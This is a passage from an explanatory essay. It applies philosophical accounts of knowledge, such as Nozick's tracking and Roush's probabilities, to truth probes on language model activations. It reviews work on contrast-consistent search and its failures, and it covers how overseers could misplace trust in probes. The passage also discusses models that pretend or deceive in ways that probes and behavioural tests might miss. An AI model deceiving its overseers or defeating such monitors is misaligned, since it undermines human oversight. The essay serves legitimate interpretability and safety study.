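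- Adding the direction to the activations for a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
- Erasing the direction from the activations for a true statement makes it answer "No".
- Neither change has much effect on its responses to unrelated instructions.

For each model, Yu and colleagues looked for sets of up to five such directions at right angles to one another. All the directions that can be made by mixing those in a set, in any non-negative amounts, form a cone. They sampled 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how often erasing a mixture turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. The table gives the average, rounded to the nearest percent.

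| Directions in the set | Qwen 14B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Three | 99% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 54% |
| Four | 91% | 99% | 100% | 79% | 43% |
| Five | 100% | 97% | 100% | 65% | 27% |

In the three larger models, almost any mixture reversed almost every answer. The side effects on 200 unrelated instructions were small. Yu and colleagues compared the cones with the truth direction from the averages method. Only one direction in each cone overlapped with it, and only slightly. If the model has a belief here, it may correspond to a region of activation space instead of a single line.

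But it isn't clear that these directions represent truth. Adding one produces "Yes" and erasing it produces "No", as we would expect if it represented answering "yes". Yu and colleagues found no significant difference when they used "true" and "false" as the answers. When they lifted the restriction on answers, the models occasionally replied "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions don't seem to be tied to particular English words. They could still represent agreement in general. One test would be to ask "Is this statement false?", so that the right answer for a true statement is "No". Another would be to use cases like the umbrella, where the model has to act on the statement instead of judging it.

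### Belief, acceptance and expert opinion

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a representation could meet the four requirements and still not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. For example, a defence lawyer may accept, for the purposes of the trial, that a client is innocent. Acceptance guides action, can concern any subject and has to be reasonably consistent, so a researcher using a probe could easily mistake it for belief.

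Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, from acceptance, which varies with the practical stakes. A lawyer who accepts a client's innocence in court might not accept it when deciding whether to lend the client money. Friedman and Duede argue that existing probes are too coarse to detect this difference.

The distinction matters for sensitivity. The lawyer would accept the client's innocence in court even if the client were guilty, which is fine because this kind of acceptance isn't supposed to track the truth. If a truth direction represents what a model accepts for the task at hand, its insensitivity might be evidence about the task but not about what the model knows.

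In principle, researchers could probe the same statement in many contexts, varying the evidence and the stakes separately, though Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research project in itself. Their objection therefore seems stronger against the probe studies done so far than against probes in general. On some accounts, moreover, people's beliefs are fragmented, and different contexts bring out different beliefs. If those accounts are right, a probe reading that changes with context could still reflect belief.

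Friedman and Duede also doubt that a probe can distinguish truth from "being widely believed by experts". This objection is harder to answer because expert opinion could meet all four requirements. It is accurate on settled questions, is fairly coherent, covers many subjects, and is useful for predicting text. But a representation of expert opinion would lack sensitivity to the truth, because it would stay the same if the facts were different and the experts hadn't noticed. This is difficult to test because researchers usually rely on expert opinion to label their statements.

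### Inferring belief from behavior

Friedman and Duede conclude that research on models' beliefs should start from behavior in a wide range of situations. Some philosophers go further and defend interpretationism. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe this view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is complex enough and attributing them is the best way to explain that behavior, and the system's internal states are not directly relevant.

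Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a test. If a model has a belief about some uncertain event, a single number standing for its degree of belief should be enough to predict how it responds to many different questions about that event. They tried this in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given basic clinical and demographic information;
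- whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, given a transcript of what another player could see;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how probable the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. Some of these framed the same decision differently. For example, in one prompt the model was to act if the probability was above 33%, in another missing a real case was twice as costly as a false alarm, and in a third the model could take a bet that would win two points or lose one. Anyone who simply maximizes the expected result should make the same choice in all three.

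Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt j, they model the probability of choosing to act as

logit P(act) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and β_j > 0

α and β depend on the prompt but not on the case, so z has to account for everything that varies from one patient or player to another. To test the model, they estimated z from the answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse.

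For the most capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly between 80% and 95% of the time (on a measure that generalizes the AUROC) and explained roughly 60% to 90% of their variance. Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Framing also swayed weaker models more easily, and they often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined for it.

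These results partly answer the worry about acceptance. The prompts varied the stakes, up to a case where missing the event was 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In the strongest model, the same degree of belief fitted the responses at all stakes, while the threshold for acting on it changed, which is how belief should behave. But the prompts stated the stakes openly and asked for a single decision, so this is a limited test.

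A behavioral test also can't replace a probe, because the main reason to want a probe is for cases where a model's answers are misleading. If a model consistently pretended to think a player was innocent, the test would find a neat degree of belief corresponding to the pretense. The test also can't distinguish a model's own estimate from its estimate of what a doctor would say. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

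Their experiments do help with the question of whose belief it would be. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of a model with identical weights can therefore seem to believe different things. The copies still have a good deal in common, since one copy's answers usually helped predict another's. It seems best to say that the weights make certain beliefs likely, but that the believer, if there is one, is the model as it runs on a particular text.

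An argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, supports the same conclusion. Helton holds that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong contrary evidence. The weights of a finished model don't change while people use it, so whatever they store fails this test. Its activations can pass, because they change when a prompt contains new evidence. Truth probes read activations, so they at least measure states that could be beliefs.

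### Knowledge without a tracking condition

So far we have assumed that knowledge is belief plus something like sensitivity or safety. Researchers who write about what language models know often mean something else. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five definitions from philosophy:

- *True belief:* the model has a true belief, also believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it.
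- *Justified true belief:* the model has a true belief and there is an adequate rationale for it.
- *Knowledge as basic:* the model has the proposition in its "knowledge bank", and we can't analyze knowledge any further.
- *Intellectual virtue:* the model has a true belief and arrived at it only because it was aiming at the truth.
- *Prediction:* the model has a true belief that helps it to make other relevant and correct predictions.

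Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly answered yes. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. It therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under the first definition. It does know under the second, because when asked to explain step by step, it gave a good account of why platypuses count as mammals despite some unusual features. It also knows under the last definition, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs gives correct predictions about most mammals.

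Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
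| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Prediction | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not know things now, and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists were about evenly divided, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. Larger shares of both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought that language models could know things in theory.

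None of the five definitions includes sensitivity or safety, so the survey didn't measure how many respondents would accept either. Fierro and colleagues credit Nozick with the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but Nozick's own account replaces justification with tracking. They take the idea of knowledge as basic from Williamson, who also holds that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong. A model could be a "knowledge bank" without meeting that condition. The intellectual virtue definition comes closest to ruling out luck, because it requires the model to have reached the truth by aiming at it. Fierro and colleagues accept that how to test a model for this is an open question.

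Another approach is to drop the requirement of belief. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, a notion that the philosopher Martin Davies developed. Linguists use a similar idea when they say that speakers know grammatical rules they can't state. On Davies's account, very roughly, a system has tacit knowledge only if the pattern in its responses has a common cause inside it. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this condition, but Budding argues that language models can. The condition is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use, and it doesn't depend on what the system would have believed if the facts had been different.

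L. A. Paul and Ilker Yildirim (2024), in *From Task Structures to World Models*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge. They grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument. People have "worldly knowledge", which draws on structured mental models of how things are and how they work. The more a language model's instrumental knowledge incorporates structured models of this kind, the closer it comes to worldly knowledge. A structured model of the world would also make it easier to work out what would be true if something were different, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular belief is sensitive or safe.

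## What counts as a nearby case for a probe

Sensitivity, adherence and safety all concern situations that did not occur. An experimenter with a truth probe has a trained model and a list of labeled sentences, all from the actual world. To test these conditions, the experimenter has to vary something and decide which of the resulting cases count as nearby.

Suppose a probe gives a high reading for "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The sentence is true but might have been false. In 1904 the Australian parliament chose a site for the capital at Dalgety, a small town in New South Wales, and only in 1908 did it settle on the Canberra area. An experimenter could in principle vary five things.

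| What varies | Example | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|
| The world, after training | Parliament moves the capital to Melbourne next year, and nobody updates the model | Sensitivity, for facts that can change |
| The world, the training text and the model | Parliament keeps to Dalgety, and a model learns from what people write in that world | Sensitivity |
| The statement | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | Globalised safety |
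| The wording or context | "Australia's capital city is Canberra" | Adherence for true statements, safety for false ones |
| The model | The developer repeats the training from a different random starting point | Adherence and safety, if training counts as part of the method |

### Facts that change after training

A finished model's weights don't change, so the probe always gives the same reading for a given sentence. If parliament moved the capital to Melbourne, the reading for the Canberra sentence would not change. Nozick calls two situations "doxically identical" for someone who would have the same beliefs in both. His examples involve dreams and brains in tanks, but the term also fits a frozen model. Unless its prompt contains news, all the ways events could go after training are doxically identical for it.

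Whether this makes the reading insensitive depends on the proposition. No later move could falsify the claim that Canberra was the capital in 2020. For the claim that Canberra is the capital now, it depends on how we understand "if Canberra were not the capital". Barrington uses David Lewis's distinction between non-backtracking and backtracking counterfactuals. A non-backtracking counterfactual keeps the past as it was and makes the change as late as possible, so the capital has only just moved and the frozen model still gives the old reading. A backtracking counterfactual lets earlier events differ too, so Parliament might have kept Dalgety as its chosen site, and the model would have been trained on different text.

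Safety is easier to satisfy. Capitals rarely move, so a reading about a capital could not easily have become false since training, though a reading about who leads a football league could. But whether a reading is safe still depends on events outside the model. *A Dilemma for any Theory of Knowledge* (Merricks, 1995) describes two worlds that share all their events up to a certain time. Because of what happens afterwards, the same belief at that time can be knowledge in one world and only accidentally true in the other.

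Something similar can happen with a frozen model. Suppose developers finish training it in January, when Canberra is Australia's capital. In one world the capital stays there. In another, parliament moves it to Melbourne in March and back to Canberra in May. In June the model's activations are the same in both worlds, so no test of them could tell the worlds apart. The probe gives the same reading for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in both, and the reading is correct. In the second world, though, it is correct only in the way that a stopped clock can be, because the probe would have given the same reading in April, when the capital was Melbourne.

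This problem concerns facts that reach a model only through its training. In the Alignment Research Center's vault example, the predictor receives new footage and a new series of actions each time. Its weights are frozen, but its activations can differ between a case where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it.

### Facts that could always have been different

For most of what a model learns in training, testing for sensitivity seems to require considering a world like the Dalgety one, where parliament kept to its first choice, people wrote about it, and developers trained a model on what they wrote. A probe on that model would presumably give the Canberra sentence a low reading, which would make the actual reading sensitive.

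That result depends on two links, one from the facts to the text and one from the text to the probe's reading. The first link fails when people would have written the same thing even if the facts had been different. If a skilled pupil had painted a picture that a museum attributes to a famous artist, cataloguers might well still have named the famous artist, and the model's belief would be insensitive however well it learned from the catalogues.

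Nobody can train a model in a world where Dalgety is Australia's capital, but an experimenter could edit a collection of documents so that they all name Dalgety as the capital, and then train a small model on them. The experimenter would be assuming that people in that world would have recorded the facts correctly, so the experiment would test only the link from the text to the probe's reading.

Nozick's rule that the method must stay the same adds a difficulty because, as Zhao (2025) points out in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, the method can go in either part of the conditional. Nozick puts it in the "if" part and asks whether S believes p in the nearest world where p is false *and S uses method M*. Other philosophers put it in the "then" part and ask whether, in the nearest world where p is false, S believes p *through M*.

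Suppose we define the method as running a model with exactly these weights. Under Nozick's version, we then consider a world where Canberra isn't the capital but the weights are the same. The probe gives the same reading there, so the reading is insensitive, as any reading based on training alone would be. Under the alternative, we consider the Dalgety world, where developers would have trained a model with different weights. Nobody there uses the original method, so the actual reading automatically counts as sensitive, even if the training was so poor that the other model would also have favored Canberra.

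Zhao illustrates this second problem by giving Nozick's grandmother such bad eyesight that she could mistake a sick person for a healthy one. She is right about her grandson only by luck. But her belief passes the test, because if he were ill, she would rely on the family's word instead of looking.

It seems better to describe the method more broadly, as training a model in this way and then running it. The weights can then differ between worlds, and a reading is sensitive only if a change in the fact would have affected the training. This works for facts settled before training, but not for the move to Melbourne, which happens too late to affect it.

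### Different sentences and different worlds

Most probe experiments compare different statements in the actual world. For example, a probe might give a high reading for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and a low one for "Sydney is the capital of Australia." This shows that the probe separates the two statements. For the Canberra reading to be sensitive, the same statement would have to get a low reading in the nearest world where it is false. The Sydney reading doesn't test this, because it is for a different statement and was taken in the actual world.

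Answers can separate true statements from false ones perfectly without being sensitive to the facts. Suppose someone tosses a coin to answer ten true-or-false questions, including whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and happens to get them all right. The coin would have landed the same way even if Canberra had not been the capital. Conversely, someone who closely followed the decision to make Canberra the capital could have a sensitive belief about it and be wrong about every other capital.

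Comparing statements can still provide indirect evidence that a probe's reading is sensitive. Chance is unlikely to explain why a probe does well on hundreds of new statements, so there must be some other explanation. Perhaps the Sydney sentence has a low reading because the training text contradicts it. If so, the Canberra sentence would also have had a low reading if the text had contradicted it. But this inference depends on the explanation as well as the score, so if a rival feature explains the score equally well, the experiment provides little reason to think that the reading is sensitive.

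The comparison more directly approximates globalised safety, which counts errors about other propositions that the same method might have delivered. The experimenter then has to choose which other propositions to include. A rule that Nozick offers for sensitivity may help. An alternative to p is relevant, he says, if it would or might be true if p were false. Papier-mâché barns matter if they stand in nearby fields, but not if they are all in another country. By this rule, Dalgety, Sydney and Melbourne are relevant alternatives to Canberra, and Baghdad is not. A test set that pairs cities with random countries consists largely of remote alternatives, so a probe could reject nearly all the alternatives in it and still accept the few relevant ones.

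Rewording the Canberra sentence doesn't change whether it is true, so the probe's reading should stay high. This requirement is close to adherence. If the original sentence is false, a high reading for a paraphrase would be a false belief that the model could easily have had, so it is relevant to safety.

Contexts are harder to classify. If the prompt introduces the sentence as part of a novel, a low reading may not be a mistake. A prompt that contains a false denial is closer to Nozick's dictator example, where a person's belief fails adherence because they would have given it up on hearing the denials. By the same standard, a reading that drops after a false denial would also fail, but this seems too strict as a general test, since people who know something often stop believing it when reliable sources deny it.

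Retraining a model from another random starting point keeps the facts and the training text the same. If one run produces a high reading for Canberra and the next does not, the original belief depended partly on luck. However, the second run also produces a different model, which is arguably a different subject. The experimenter usually has to train a new probe for it, because a direction in one model's activations needn't mean anything in another's. The result is therefore better evidence about the training procedure than about the original model. Training a model to accept a falsehood changes the model but not the world, so it doesn't test sensitivity.

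### Demski's dominoes

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has applied Nozick's conditions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center's account of the problem doesn't define knowledge, and Demski thinks that a solution may need a definition. He considers Nozick's but objects to its use of counterfactuals. His argument runs as follows:

1. A predictor has seen someone push over the first in a chain of dominoes, and it knows that nothing will interfere with the chain.
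2. It therefore knows that the last domino will fall.
3. If someone intervened to stop the last domino from falling, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because its information would be the same.
4. So if we interpret sensitivity as a counterfactual, the predictor doesn't know that the last domino will fall.

Demski concludes that we should interpret "would" in terms of conditional probability. We then ask how likely the predictor is to predict a fall, given that the last domino doesn't fall, rather than what it would predict if we held that domino up.

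Demski then simplifies the conditions by setting two of them aside. We can't check whether p is true, because we want to learn about things we can't observe. Finding out whether the predictor believes p is the main difficulty that the reporter, the component that answers our questions, is supposed to overcome. He combines the remaining conditions, sensitivity and adherence, into a single requirement that p correlate highly with the reporter's saying that p. He holds that a high correlation is both necessary and sufficient for trusting the reporter.

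Nozick could object that the intervention doesn't show the belief to be insensitive. Holding up the last domino is a non-backtracking change, which leaves earlier events as they were, but the nearest world where that domino stays up may be one where nobody pushed the first. The predictor would then have seen no push and expected no fall, so its belief would be sensitive. Barrington argues that Nozick has to allow backtracking, because otherwise nobody who sees lightning could know that thunder will follow.

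Demski's stipulation that nothing will interfere makes this reply more plausible, because it suggests that a world with interference is remote. But backtracking isn't always the smaller change. If a machine was certain to push the first domino and a passing cat nearly knocked over the middle of the chain, a world with a gap in the chain might well be closer.

Zhao's discussion of the rubbish chute raises another obstacle. Some philosophers argue by backtracking that the belief that the bag is in the basement is sensitive. They suggest that if the bag weren't there, its owner would have been busy with something else or the chute would have been closed for maintenance. Zhao replies that the owner's method includes seeing the bag go down. Nozick's version of sensitivity covers only worlds where the owner uses that method, so if the bag isn't in the basement, it must have snagged, and the belief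 is insensitive. Putting the method in the "then" part of the conditional would avoid this result, but it would also make the half-blind grandmother's belief sensitive.

The domino case also depends on how the method is described. If the method includes having seen the first domino fall, only worlds with interference count, and Demski is right that sensitivity fails. If the method is to watch the start of the chain and work out what will happen, worlds where nobody pushed the first domino also count. Nozick's wording doesn't settle which description is right.

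### Roush's conditional probabilities

Sherrilyn Roush had already worked out a version of tracking based on conditional probability in a book, *Tracking Truth*. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of the book, sets out its definition. Write b(p) for "S believes p". S knows p by tracking if p is true, S believes p, and

P(b(p) | p) > 0.95 and P(not-b(p) | not-p) > 0.95

The first probability corresponds to adherence and the second to sensitivity. By Roush's definition, S believes p if S would stake at least 19 times as much on p as on its negation, which for a consistent bettor means a probability of at least 95%. The analogous rule for a probe would count only readings of 0.95 or more as beliefs, though a probe's reading isn't a betting rate.

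This doesn't remove the difficulty about the dominoes. Suppose a predictor watches the start of 1,000 recordings. In 100 of them nobody pushes the first domino, and the last one stays up. In the other 900 somebody pushes it, but in two of these a cat breaks the chain off camera. The predictor expects a fall in all 900. The last domino stays up in 102 of the 1,000 recordings, and the predictor correctly expects no fall in 100 of those, or 98%, which is high enough to meet Roush's condition. But if we count only recordings where the first domino falls, the last one stays up twice and the predictor is wrong both times, so the rate is 0%.

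Choosing which recordings to count means deciding what belongs to the method. Arló-Costa makes a similar point about Roush's book, which uses hypothetical scenarios to help determine the probabilities. These scenarios serve the same purpose as Nozick's comparisons of similarity between worlds and raise the same problems.

If no cat ever appears, there are no recordings where the first domino falls and the last doesn't. The conditional probability is then undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Arló-Costa raises this as a general objection, since counterfactuals often concern things that have no chance of happening. He thinks a more sophisticated theory of probability could solve the problem.

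Arló-Costa's deeper objection is that conditional probabilities and counterfactuals follow different logics. Conditionals based on probability treat "if A and B, then C" as equivalent to "if A, then if B, then C", and he knows of no system of counterfactuals that does. He therefore calls the replacement "a change of theme". This objection matters less to Demski, who wants to know when to trust a reporter and doesn't need to preserve Nozick's analysis.

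We also need to know whose probabilities these are. Roush accepts that the definition becomes incoherent if they are the believer's own, so Arló-Costa assigns them to an observer who is deciding whether someone else knows. He discusses Alvin Goldman's example of Sam, who correctly recognizes Judy across the street but couldn't have told her from her twin, Trudy. Whether Sam knows it is Judy depends on whether it might have been Trudy, and the observer judges that. For a probe, the observer is the overseer, so two overseers who expect different kinds of cases could reach different verdicts on the same readings.

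A threshold of 95% also causes trouble for conjunctions. Suppose p and q are both true with probability 90%, only p is true with probability 5%, and only q with probability 5%. Each has a probability of 95%, but "p and q" has only 90%. Someone could therefore believe p and believe q without believing "p and q". Roush's book added a clause meant to secure closure, the principle that people know what they infer from things they know, but Arló-Costa argues that the clause fails to secure it. In *Sensitivity and Closure* (2012), Roush revises the definition and argues that the benefits of closure follow without the clause.

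### One probe in two settings

Demski also warns that a high correlation during training may not last once the system is in use. The human simulator is an example, because its answers match the truth until someone tampers with the camera. But a probe can become untrustworthy even if its error rates stay the same.

Suppose an experimenter collects 1,000 nearby cases, which are neighboring statements in various wordings, and counts any probe reading above 0.5 as "true". In the first setting, 900 of the statements are true, and the probe labels 855 of them true, along with 20 of the 100 false ones. In the second setting, only 100 of the statements are true, but the probe has the same error rate on true statements and the same error rate on false ones as before.

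| | 900 true, 100 false | 100 true, 900 false |
|---|---|---|
| True statements that the probe labels true | 855 of 900 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| False statements that it rejects | 80 of 100 (80%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| "True" readings that are right | 855 of 875 (97.7%) | 95 of 275 (34.5%) |
| Correlation between truth and a "true" reading | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The share of true statements that the probe accepts resembles adherence, and the share of falsehoods that it rejects resembles sensitivity. Both stay the same between the two settings, but the share of "true" readings that are correct, which resembles safety, falls sharply. An overseer could easily move from one setting to the other, for example by testing a probe on ordinary statements and then using it only on answers that already seem suspicious.

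The reason is simple arithmetic. The probe is 4.75 times as likely to label a true statement true as a false one (0.95 divided by 0.20), so

odds that a "true" reading is right = 4.75 × (number of true statements / number of false statements)

The odds that a "true" reading is right are almost 43 to 1 when there are nine true statements for every false one, but about 0.53 to 1 when that ratio is reversed. For 95% of its "true" readings to be right in the reversed case, the probe could accept only five of the 900 falsehoods, instead of 180.

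The factor of 4.75 is a likelihood ratio. Arló-Costa mentions that Nozick considered using such ratios to express tracking, but apparently preferred his counterfactuals. Roush's thresholds would exclude this probe in both settings, because it rejects only 80% of falsehoods and its 95% acceptance rate for true statements equals the threshold, which it would have to exceed.

Demski's single correlation falls only from 0.68 to 0.50, even though "true" readings go from nearly always right to mostly wrong. His claim that a high correlation is sufficient for trust holds when the correlation is close to 1, because all the other rates must then be high too. At the levels in this example, an overseer needs the separate rates and an estimate of how many statements are false.

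The AUROC shows none of this, because it depends only on how the probe ranks true statements against false ones. It is the same in both settings if the readings within each group are distributed the same way. It also doesn't determine the error rates. The first setting has 90,000 pairs of one true and one false statement. The probe must rank 68,400 of them correctly, because it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one, and 900 incorrectly, because it does the reverse. The ranking of the other pairs depends on the exact readings, so the same errors could give an AUROC anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99.

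A probe can have a perfect AUROC and still reject no falsehoods. If every true statement has a reading above 0.9 and every false one has a reading between 0.6 and 0.8, the ranking is perfect, but a probe with a cutoff below 0.6 labels everything true. An experimenter can correct this by moving the cutoff to 0.85, if readings in new cases follow the same pattern.

### Where rates and conditions come apart

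The rates in the example describe a collection of cases, but the philosophers' conditions apply to one belief at a time. Suppose the 80 falsehoods that the probe rejects are all about cities, and the 20 that it accepts are all about medicines. The 80% average is then a poor guide to any particular reading. For a statement about a medicine, the false cases that matter most may be the ones the probe accepts.

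A rate also gives every case the same weight. Under the safety condition, just one of the 20 false acceptances could make a belief unsafe if it is close enough, so an experimenter would have to judge how close each case is as well as count the cases.

Lotteries show that a very high rate of correct readings may not be enough. Suppose a probe labels "this ticket will lose" true for each of a million tickets, one of which will win. Its readings are 99.9999% accurate, but it fails to reject the only false statement, the one about the winning ticket. If any ticket could easily have won, as Zhao holds, the readings aren't safe either.

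Finally, good rates don't guarantee that an overseer has any reason to trust the probe. Barrington imagines a patient who chooses a medical test that a great deal of evidence has discredited. By extraordinary coincidence, the evidence is misleading and the test is extremely accurate. The patient's belief in the result tracks the truth, but Barrington denies that it is knowledge, though he grants that philosophers who share Nozick's view of evidence may disagree. In another case, someone dislikes a doctor so much that they believe the opposite of whatever he tells them. The doctor happens to be lying, so these beliefs also track the truth. An overseer who reverses the readings of a probe with an AUROC of 0.05 does something similar, but at least has a good reason to if they have measured that score on relevant cases.

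## Features that coincide with truth in the training data

An overseer who knows a probe's error rates also needs to know what the probe responds to, because the rates may not hold in new cases. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe on sentences about capitals and happens to choose only countries whose capital is also their largest city. The true sentences name Paris, Tokyo and Lima, and the false ones name Lyon, Osaka and Cusco. Naming the country's largest city is then a rival feature, meaning a property other than truth that fits the labels on every training example. A probe that detects this feature will do as well on these countries as one that detects truth. Training or testing on more countries of this kind won't distinguish the two, but including Australia will, because its capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney.

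A probe that responds to a rival feature may not be sensitive to the truth, because the feature may stay the same when the fact changes. If the French government had moved permanently to Lyon, Paris would probably still be the largest city in France, so a probe that responds to city size would still give "Paris is the capital of France" a high reading. A probe that responds to whether encyclopedias agree with a sentence is less of a problem, because encyclopedias would have reported the move and the probe's reading would have changed.

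### Contrast-consistent search

People can only label sentences according to what they believe, so a direction found from those labels could always track human opinion instead of truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this problem by using no labels. They assumed that what a model knows should be logically consistent, so "yes" and "no" can't both be true answers to the same question. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which the readings follow this rule.

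For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they made a contrast pair: the question followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and the question followed by "No" (x⁻). The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". A linear probe then turned each version into a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

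[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is small when the two readings add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the readings is close to 0. Readings of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two readings of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and readings of 1 and 0 give a loss of 0. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction stands for "true". For simplicity, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

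The method had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They argued that few other features of a language model were likely to be consistent in the way that truth is.

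### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a reading of 1 and "No" a reading of 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse whenever it doesn't. It would answer "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", and "no" to every question in arithmetic. Its loss would be zero because each pair of readings consists of a 1 and a 0, and the loss doesn't constrain how the answers to different questions relate.

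A second theorem covers probes with less extreme readings. We can reverse any probe's answers to any set of questions without changing the loss, if we first correct a slight bias in the loss's second term.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. A probe that detects animals must give opposite readings for the two halves of a pair, so it needs a direction that represents the combination of animal and answer, not just the animal. Whether training finds a probe for truth therefore depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

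Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features. In one experiment, the language model Chinchilla processed film reviews, and the probe had to classify each as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many of 50 runs from different starting weights, the probe identified the inserted word perfectly. Two simpler methods that use contrast pairs without the negation rule also picked up the inserted word.

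A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

That explanation doesn't work for another experiment, in which the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, but it never gave her view of that text. In almost half the runs, contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, although it did well on other topics. The simpler methods were mostly right about both.

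A probe trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. The activations still carried the right answer, but it was no longer the most prominent feature. The distracting words were random and agreed with the truth only about half the time, so correct labels were enough to keep the probe from relying on them.

One possible remedy is to use more logic. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a group of researchers, compares the search to Ramsification, a philosophical method that defines a new term as whatever makes the theory containing it as true as possible. Truth would then be whichever feature behaves as truth should. If another feature also fits, Hänni advises adding requirements that truth meets and the other feature doesn't, such as obeying rules of inference. This would exclude the animal probe, which outputs "yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?".

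Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement can rule out many features that coincide with truth in the training data, but it is weakest against features that represent someone else's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, because this helps to predict what they write. A fairly coherent set of beliefs obeys the same logic as the truth, and so does a human simulator's representation of what people would conclude, so the requirement might not exclude either.

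Later work has not solved the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately, so that a distracting feature has less effect. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods against more natural distracting features and found none of them reliable. The methods included a probe trained on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers, in the hope that it would generalize to harder questions. In one test, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and they altered one of the two at random by adding punctuation, changing the tense or adding a character's approval. In another, the prompt asked whether a political claim was factually correct, but most methods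 detected the claim's political leaning instead.

These methods are meant for questions that people can't answer themselves. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same study, warns that in such cases a method's failure may stay hidden until it has done serious harm.

### Allies and rivals

Correct labels don't help distinguish truth from another feature if the two agree in every labeled case. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change from trial to trial so that no letter always stands for 1.

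| User | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
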